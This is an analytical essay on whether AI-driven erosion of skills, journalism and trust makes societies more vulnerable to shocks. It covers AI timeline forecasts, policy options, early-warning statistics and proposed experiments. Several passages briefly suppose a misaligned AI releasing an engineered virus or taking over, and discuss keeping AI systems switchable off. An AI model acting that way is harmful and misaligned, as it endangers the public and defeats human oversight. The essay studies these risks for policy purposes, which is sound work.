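Almost any organisation can claim to protect society from erosion. A museum could say that it builds trust, and a broadband company could say that it speeds up warnings. In the extreme case, someone could call public indifference to catastrophe a risk factor and attribute nearly all the risk to it, but this wouldn't show them what to fund.

A funding proposal should at least identify something people need in an emergency, give evidence that AI is on balance reducing it, show that its loss makes shocks worse, and estimate how much of it the money would restore. Few proposals do well on all four. In the COVID-19 data, trust in other people had the strongest association with infections, but there is no good evidence that AI has reduced it, and governments don't know how to produce it on demand. There is good evidence that AI takes readers away from local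 reporting, but the effect of that loss on deaths in an emergency is a guess. Practising without AI looks better, because a hospital can find out in an afternoon whether its staff still know how to manage without it.

The harms could also be real but never compound. AI might put people out of work and fill courts with fabricated citations without making any pandemic deadlier. Suppose the hypothetical budget attributed half of the vulnerability to AI, and that half turns out not to exist. The three shocks then contribute 0.15 percent, and reducing vulnerability by 20 percent lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.06. The programme keeps half its value, since a weakness is worth repairing whatever caused it. The mistake would matter more for the choice of remedy. If AI had not caused a shortage of nurses, restricting AI would do nothing about it, while hiring nurses would still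 help.

### Is there time for slow erosion?

If AI soon learns to do nearly all intellectual work, something larger may happen before slow erosion gets far. Forecasts of when AI will reach that level differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives very roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

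Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, expect a narrower milestone much sooner. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their simplest model takes the factor by which AI speeds up programming, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the factor is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that the milestone comes at a factor of 20. The result then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. With a starting factor of 1.04, which he treats as a lower bound, the milestone moves to 2030. Halstead gives a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All three forecast how fast AI could progress if nobody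 slowed it down.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Among the people tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one moved their forecast to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

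The experts' distant dates may be too late. The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate, by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Short timelines considerably weaken the argument about slow erosion. If the chance that a shock becomes a catastrophe rises by half a percentage point a year, it will have risen by only about 1.5 points by the start of 2030, compared with more than 10 by 2050. But faster AI may also erode institutions faster, as the accelerating flow of papers to arXiv suggests. And societies will have to manage very capable AI with whatever strength they have when it arrives.

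Timelines matter even more for choosing between ways of strengthening society. A ten-year programme to train epidemiologists makes sense if the surveyed experts are right. But Halstead forecasts an 80 percent chance that AI will automate programming before the first trainees finish, and nobody can say what an epidemiologist's job will be by then. Practising how to work without computers is useful within weeks on either forecast. Since the forecasts disagree by decades, quick measures should come first, with some money for slow ones in case the later dates are right.

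### Four kinds of policy

Policies differ in what they act on:

| Acts on | Example | In a natural pandemic | Against an AI takeover | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The press | Pay for local reporting | Helps if people use and believe it | Little direct help | Years |
| The pulse | Check orders for synthetic DNA | No help | Makes one weapon harder to get | Months to years |
| The timing | Hold back a dangerous model while hospitals fix their software | No help | Helps if people use the delay | At once, but temporarily |
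| Fallback capacity | Keep staff who can work without AI | Provides spare hands | Makes it easier to switch AI off | Weeks to months |

Reducing the press is hard because no single actor creates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish latent risks, where many people do something without knowing the harm, from commons risks, where they know the harm but each gains by continuing. Asbestos was a latent risk until doctors noticed that it harmed people's health. The erosion of skills by AI may be latent now and become a commons risk later, when every hospital knows that the country needs reserve staff but hopes that other hospitals will employ them. Better research helps with the latent risk, but the commons risk needs a rule that binds all hospitals. It should protect the skills people would otherwise lose while leaving hospitals free to use AI, because AI also finds tumours that doctors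 miss.

Preventing the pulse is the best choice where a few people or companies control its source, as with synthetic DNA, but it doesn't help with volcanic eruptions. Heavy penalties can also backfire because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, fear of blame leads people to hide risks.

Trying to keep the press and the pulse apart by delaying the pulse can make things worse if the press continues in the meantime. Suppose regulators hold back a model that would help attackers for two years, while erosion adds half a percentage point a year to the chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe. By the end of the delay, that chance is one percentage point higher, unless repairs have offset the erosion. A pause in developing new models doesn't stop hospitals and newspapers from replacing staff with existing ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August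 2026, makes tentative proposals for American regulation. On the press-pulse view, the value of such proposals depends heavily on what happens during the delay they create. Sometimes the best way to keep the press and the pulse apart is to act early. For example, a bank that has to replace its cryptography should do it while the engineers who understand the old system still work there.

Fallback capacity is the most useful of the four if it's unclear which view of AI risk is right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that plans for a spreading disaster should survive it, so instructions for a power cut shouldn't be kept on a computer. Likewise, a hospital's plan for working without its AI assistant shouldn't depend on that assistant. Fallbacks limit the harm if a shock hits a weakened society, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes. They also help if the decisive hypothesis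 is right, because hospitals can shut down a suspicious system early without endangering patients, though they won't help once an AI is too powerful to shut down. Hospitals that trust their fallbacks may rely on AI more, but Ord argues that such reactions usually cancel only part of the added safety.

Early detection of new viruses, vaccine production that can expand quickly, and tested communication channels between governments are worth having on either view. They would also help if a misaligned AI released an engineered virus. The case for funding local news depends much more on the slow-erosion argument, and the case for research on controlling superintelligent systems depends more on the risk of sudden takeover.

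Recovery after a collapse deserves some money too, though it is hard to say how much. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten futures over a thousand years. The outcomes depended most on how fast a civilisation used up its resources and how much of them it regained after a collapse. In one future, a society has 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so they last 333 years if no disaster comes first. After a collapse, it lies dormant for 40 years and regains 15 percent of the original stock, which is enough for another 50 years, whereas 30 percent would be enough for 100.

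These values are assumptions. In the model, a working society can never find substitutes for the resources it uses up, so resources are bound to look important. The model also can't test the press-pulse claim, because each of its random disasters causes collapse whatever condition civilisation is in, so resilience can't affect the outcome.

### What Kasirzadeh and Bales recommend

Kasirzadeh proposes two kinds of oversight. For sudden risks from superintelligence, she wants central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict development rules and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks. She thinks separate frameworks for social and existential risks leave gaps where harm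 can build up unnoticed. She also argues that research on how social harms compound should get as much attention as research on the failures of superintelligence.

Her argument does not show that an equal split is the right amount, though proposing one is a reasonable protest against neglect. The hypothetical budget changed with each change of assumption. The first few researchers in a neglected field may achieve more than the thousandth in a crowded one, which supports expanding work on compounding harms from its present size, but the expansion could stop well before half.

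Bales is more tentative. He says he has not established that the risk calls for mitigation, and offers two conjectures about what to do if it does. One is to limit the concentration of power, which plays a part in all three of his routes to catastrophe. The other is to protect society's ability to think about its problems and deal with them cooperatively. Both would help against a takeover as well as slow decline.

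The two sets of recommendations partly conflict. Anyone who captured an international body strong enough to control all advanced AI would gain more power than they could by capturing any single company. Kasirzadeh's network of sector bodies avoids this danger and would be easier to start, because many of the regulators already exist. But the regulators would have to recognise when accumulated damage was approaching a critical level, and she leaves open how to determine that level.

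## How to measure erosion and its interaction with shocks

To recognise when damage is approaching a critical level, a regulator would need to measure four things. For a health agency, these are how many experienced staff it has lost (the press), how many of those it lost because of AI, how quickly and how well it could handle an outbreak today (its response capacity), and how many more people a given outbreak would kill because that capacity has fallen. The claim that AI-driven erosion makes shocks worse depends on the number of extra deaths, which is also the hardest of the four to measure.

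### What existing monitoring covers

Most monitoring of AI risk examines AI systems, not the societies that use them. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the leading companies' safety frameworks generally assess what their models can do, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. These tests help estimate how likely a pulse is. They may also give some idea of which jobs AI will soon take over, but they don't measure the condition of the hospitals that would have to treat the victims of an attack.

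The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on harm from individual models. According to Chin, it lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its drafters did consider interactions, since "compounding or cascading" effects are among the features it uses to select risks. But no single model causes a newspaper to close or a health agency to lose its staff, so a company could follow the code faithfully without anyone measuring the erosion. The International AI Safety Report covers systemic risks more broadly, but it reviews existing research, so it can't provide measurements missing from that research.

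Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, capture part of the press and part of AI's contribution to it, but they miss harms that nobody notices. Judges caught the fabricated citations in the 2,000 court decisions mentioned earlier, whereas a doctor who gradually finds fewer growths in colonoscopies produces no incident to report. The number of reports also rises when people look harder, and falls when they get used to a problem and stop reporting it.

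Indices can measure trust and state capacity in a society, but the capacity indices poorly predicted how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody knows how much AI has changed trust.

### How slow recovery could give a warning

Ecologists have a method that might detect lost resilience before a disaster, even if nobody knows what caused the loss. It relies on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly as it nears a tipping point.

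A storm might add 100 patients to a hospital's waiting list. A hospital in good condition that clears 80 percent of the excess each month would have 20 extra patients left after one month and 4 after two. A weakened hospital that clears only 20 percent a month would have 80 left after one month and 64 after two.

Strikes, heatwaves and influenza keep disturbing the list. After a month, 20% of each disturbance remains in the healthy hospital and 80% in the weakened one. The correlation between successive monthly figures equals this share (0.2 or 0.8), so one month's figure is a poor guide to the next in the healthy hospital and a much better one in the weakened hospital.

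What remains of each disturbance also adds to the next, so the length of the list varies more. If the monthly disturbances have variance s², the list has variance s²/(1 − r²), where r is the share of a disturbance that remains after a month. The variance is 1.04s² for the healthy hospital and 2.78s² for the weakened one. An analyst with only the monthly figures could therefore look for a rise in both correlation and variance.

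The threshold model from earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ + a, behaves the same way. A small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, where x is the society's resting state, and this rate falls to zero at the tipping point.

| Press (a) | Rate of recovery | Correlation of readings one time unit apart | Variance (no press = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 1.51 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
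| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the rise in correlation comes late. At a press of 0.30, about a quarter of shocks would already tip this society, compared with one in twenty at the start, but the correlation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.42. Telling those two values apart takes roughly 85 readings at each level of press, or 170 years of annual statistics if the time unit is a year. More frequent readings would shorten that period, but only to a limited extent.

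Variance can also rise for other reasons, such as stronger outside disturbances. Researchers therefore often report it together with the correlation, as Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) note in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*.

### Did past societies slow down before they changed?

Probably the best test on a human society uses old building timber. Tree rings show the exact year Pueblo people in the southwestern United States felled each tree. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used yearly counts of felled trees from about 500 to 1300. Construction collapsed five times, and in most cases people then changed their settlements, architecture and pottery. Correlation and variance, usually measured over 60 years at a time, rose before all but one of these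 transformations. Scheffer and colleagues estimated a probability of about 0.4 percent that correlation would rise this consistently by chance.

Tree rings also record the climate, so this case can help test whether a press makes a pulse worse. Bad years for maize occurred throughout the eight centuries, and two of the periods ended in bad years that were less severe than some the same societies had already survived. We would expect this if poor harvests did more harm to a society that had lost resilience. In another period, though, building declined before the drought arrived, so the drought can't have started the decline.

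The exception was the most dramatic case, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s during a severe climatic downturn. There was no clear warning beforehand, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes. The record before it was also short, so the researchers may have missed a signal.

Downey, Haas and Shennan found a similar result in Neolithic Europe. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) describes how they estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. In seven of nine regions, correlation and variance rose before the population collapsed. Radiocarbon dates are imprecise, which blurs neighbouring years together and could raise the correlation by itself. The researchers used simulations to test this and other biases, and concluded that the biases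 were unlikely to explain the pattern.

Even a real signal may not mean that disaster is coming. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) found that settlement sizes became more variable before a violent collapse at Mesa Verde and, less strongly, before a peaceful change at Zuni.

### False alarms and silent collapses

These archaeologists started with societies that had already collapsed or changed, which can make a warning signal look more reliable than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations in conditions that never got worse. Chance alone wiped out 266 of them, and many of these showed rising correlation and variance beforehand. A stable population can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses, and such a run looks like slowing down. In the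 Pueblo record the rise lasted for decades, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the Pueblo study had no comparison group of similar societies that stayed the same.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures from ten Italian honey bee hives. Five were heavily infested with mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The warning signals rose in both groups. The researchers calculated the probability that a collapsing hive would show a stronger trend than a surviving one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance and correlation scored between 0.32 and 0.53. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 in daily data and 0.66 in readings taken every 20 minutes.

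Rising variance in stock prices also gives false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) found 16 episodes of strongly rising variance in 115 years of the Dow Jones index. Nine came three months to five years before a crash or lesser crisis, and no crisis followed the other seven. Variance rose strongly before every major crash. A regulator could accept that record if a warning led only to a minor response, such as an extra inspection of the banks, but not if it meant halting lending. The correlation between successive values never rose strongly, so Guttal and colleagues think the markets were not near a tipping point but were being hit by larger disturbances.

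Signals can also be missing when a collapse is close. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos showed this in fairly simple ecosystem models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013). Researchers may be measuring a part of the system that is not slowing down. For example, a ministry that tracked waiting lists might see no change in them even if the public was about to stop following advice. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) also warns against treating a missing signal as evidence of safety.

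*Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that human behaviour can mute the usual warning signals in models that combine it with an environment, although data on the people sometimes give better warning than data on the environment.

*Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) reports that in modern countries, correlation and variance were slightly lower before collapses than in comparison countries. This is the opposite of the expected warning signal, though neither difference was statistically significant. The countries that collapsed already scored higher on the paper's main index ten years earlier, and their scores did not rise further. *Candidacy and Trigger* interprets these results as a sign that something outside the system triggered the collapses. A press that had levelled off could produce the same pattern, because vulnerability would be high but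 no longer changing.

The need for long records may be the biggest obstacle. In simulated bee colonies, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting signal in one year of data, however often they took readings, but with much longer records a signal appeared after about 1,600 days. Downey says in the University of Maryland's *New Research by Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs* that only archaeology has the necessary data for human populations. Faster change may make detection even harder, since *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* found in simulations that how fast a stress grows can significantly affect whether its signals are detectable.

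Dakos and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research and found that most case studies reported success with early warning signals. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues point out in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) that researchers have mostly studied systems that did shift. In their data from nine lakes, which included stable periods, most signals did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were true critical transitions. Critical slowing down is still a reasonable account of how resilience is lost, but governments shouldn't rely on it to warn them of AI-driven erosion.

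### Timing the recovery from small shocks

A more direct method is to wait for a known disturbance and time the recovery. Dakos and colleagues explain that this is often difficult because researchers need a clearly defined disturbance and need to know when the system is back to normal. Organisations often meet both conditions. For example, a computer failure starts at a particular minute, and a hospital knows how many patients it usually treats.

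The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 caused the same fault at many organisations on the same day. After the next such failure, researchers could compare hospitals that depend heavily on AI with similar hospitals that don't. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) applies a related idea to networks, using differences between a network's parts as warning signs instead of a long series of measurements from one part.

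Fast recovery from small shocks doesn't guarantee that a hospital would survive a large one. A hospital may cope with a one-day outage by postponing operations, but it can't postpone them throughout a three-month outage.

### A study that could count against compounding

Emergency exercises can simulate a severe shock without harming anyone. Researchers can use them to measure how long people take to reach the correct decision, and compare those who have relied on AI with those who haven't.

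Imagine that 200 local health departments want an AI tool for investigating outbreaks. A lottery gives it to 100 of them now and to the rest a year later. All of them receive the same short training, so everyone can use the tool in the exercises. After a year, each department's team works through three simulated outbreaks in random order:

- an ordinary cluster of food poisoning, without the tool
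- a severe outbreak of an unfamiliar virus, without the tool
- an equally severe outbreak, with the tool

The outcome is the number of simulated days until the team orders the right measure, which outside experts choose in advance. The people who run the exercises don't know which teams spent the year with AI. The table shows how much slower those teams might be than the others when no team has AI.

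| Possible result | Delay in ordinary outbreak | Delay in severe outbreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI compounds with the shock | 0.5 days | 3.5 days | 3 days |
| Skills decline equally for both | 1 day | 1 day | 0 |
| No loss of skill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working with AI taught them something | 0 | −2 days | −2 days |

The difference in the last column tests whether erosion and the shock interact. A day's delay may cause more deaths in the severe outbreak, but this is true whatever causes the delay. If the times typically vary between teams by about 4 days in the severe outbreak and 2 in the ordinary one, 200 teams would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 1.2 days.

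The researchers should publish their rule for interpreting the result before they start. For example, they could count the result as evidence against compounding if the whole 95 percent range lies below 2 days. If infections double every five days, a 2-day delay means about a third more infections. An estimate of 0.5 days, with a range from −0.7 to 1.7, would meet this rule. An estimate of 3 days, with a range from 1.8 to 4.2, would support compounding, and a 3-day delay would mean about 50 percent more infections.

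The exercise with the tool tests AI's net effect. If the teams that had used AI all year handle this outbreak faster with the tool than the other teams handle theirs without it, adopting AI has probably made severe outbreaks less dangerous as long as the tool keeps working. The remaining danger would come from shocks that disable the tool.

This design avoids the prosecutor's fallacy because the lottery creates the groups before anything goes wrong. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments for the same reason. But teams may try harder in a drill than on an ordinary night, and a year may be too short for experienced people to lose skills. The study would also miss any harm from public distrust, because the simulation doesn't include people refusing to stay at home.

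### Asking forecasters about the same shock twice

Exercises can't show how many people would die in a real pandemic. Researchers could ask forecasters to estimate the death toll of a precisely described pandemic in the same country, both if the health agency keeps its present capacity and if it has lost a third of its experienced staff. If the median forecasts were 2 and 3 deaths per 1,000 people, the forecasters would expect the loss of staff to raise the toll by half.

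The question has to specify why capacity is low. Otherwise forecasters may imagine a country that is also poor or at war, and their answers will include the effects of poverty and war. It is also better to give each forecaster only one of the two conditions, chosen at random, because people who see both may feel they ought to give different answers.

The forecasts would show only what informed people believe. Severe pandemics are too rare for researchers to check most of these beliefs, and only one of the two conditions can come true in a given country. But researchers could ask similar questions about next winter's influenza or the next large computer failure, across many hospitals with different staffing levels, and then give more weight to forecasters who had judged the effect of staffing well.

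### How much of the decline is due to AI?

None of these measurements alone shows why capacity has changed. For example, suppose average scores in emergency drills fall from 80 to 70 over three years at hospitals that adopt AI, and from 78 to 73 at similar hospitals that don't. The adopters' scores fell by 5 points more, so the best estimate of AI's effect is a 5-point drop. This assumes that both groups would have declined at the same rate without AI, which would be wrong if the adopters bought AI because they were already losing staff. To check this, researchers need scores from several years before adoption.

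Measuring erosion also requires knowing who uses which system, for what, and since when. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, found that corporate secrecy and the speed of development prevented precise estimates of AI's environmental harm. They propose standardised public measures and independent checks in place of companies' own reports. The same obstacles would affect estimates of lost skills, and similar rules would help.

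Comparison groups are also disappearing. Once every hospital uses AI, nobody can observe how a similar hospital performs without it. Rough measurements of capacity taken now are therefore more useful than precise ones taken in ten years.

### When a measure becomes a target

If a health department's budget depends on how quickly it reaches a correct decision in exercises, its staff will rehearse the scenarios they expect and send their best people. The score will improve even if the department would do no better in a real outbreak. Unannounced exercises with new scenarios and randomly chosen staff would make the score harder to inflate. Keeping some results confidential and free of consequences would also help, because managers have a reason to hide weaknesses if revealing them reduces their funding.

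Warning signals based on variance are easy to distort too. A ministry that publishes three-month averages to make its figures look steadier will lower their variance and raise the correlation between successive readings, even though nothing has changed in the hospitals.

### Numbers with nothing behind them

A risk model that uses an "interaction coefficient", a number for how much one risk worsens another, needs measurements to set that number. For instance, a model might score disinformation at 4 and a pandemic at 5, and calculate the total as 4 + 5 + k × 4 × 5, where k is the coefficient. The total is 9 if k is 0, 19 if k is 0.5, and 5 if k is −0.2, so the choice of k decides whether the combination looks alarming or reassuring. Without measurements, experts who agree on a value for k may just be making the same guess.

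A published coefficient is no better than a guess unless its author can state which shocks it comes from, which groups were compared, how uncertain it is, and whether it is additive or multiplicative. The tripling of vulnerability in the earlier tables is invented, so it doesn't meet this standard.
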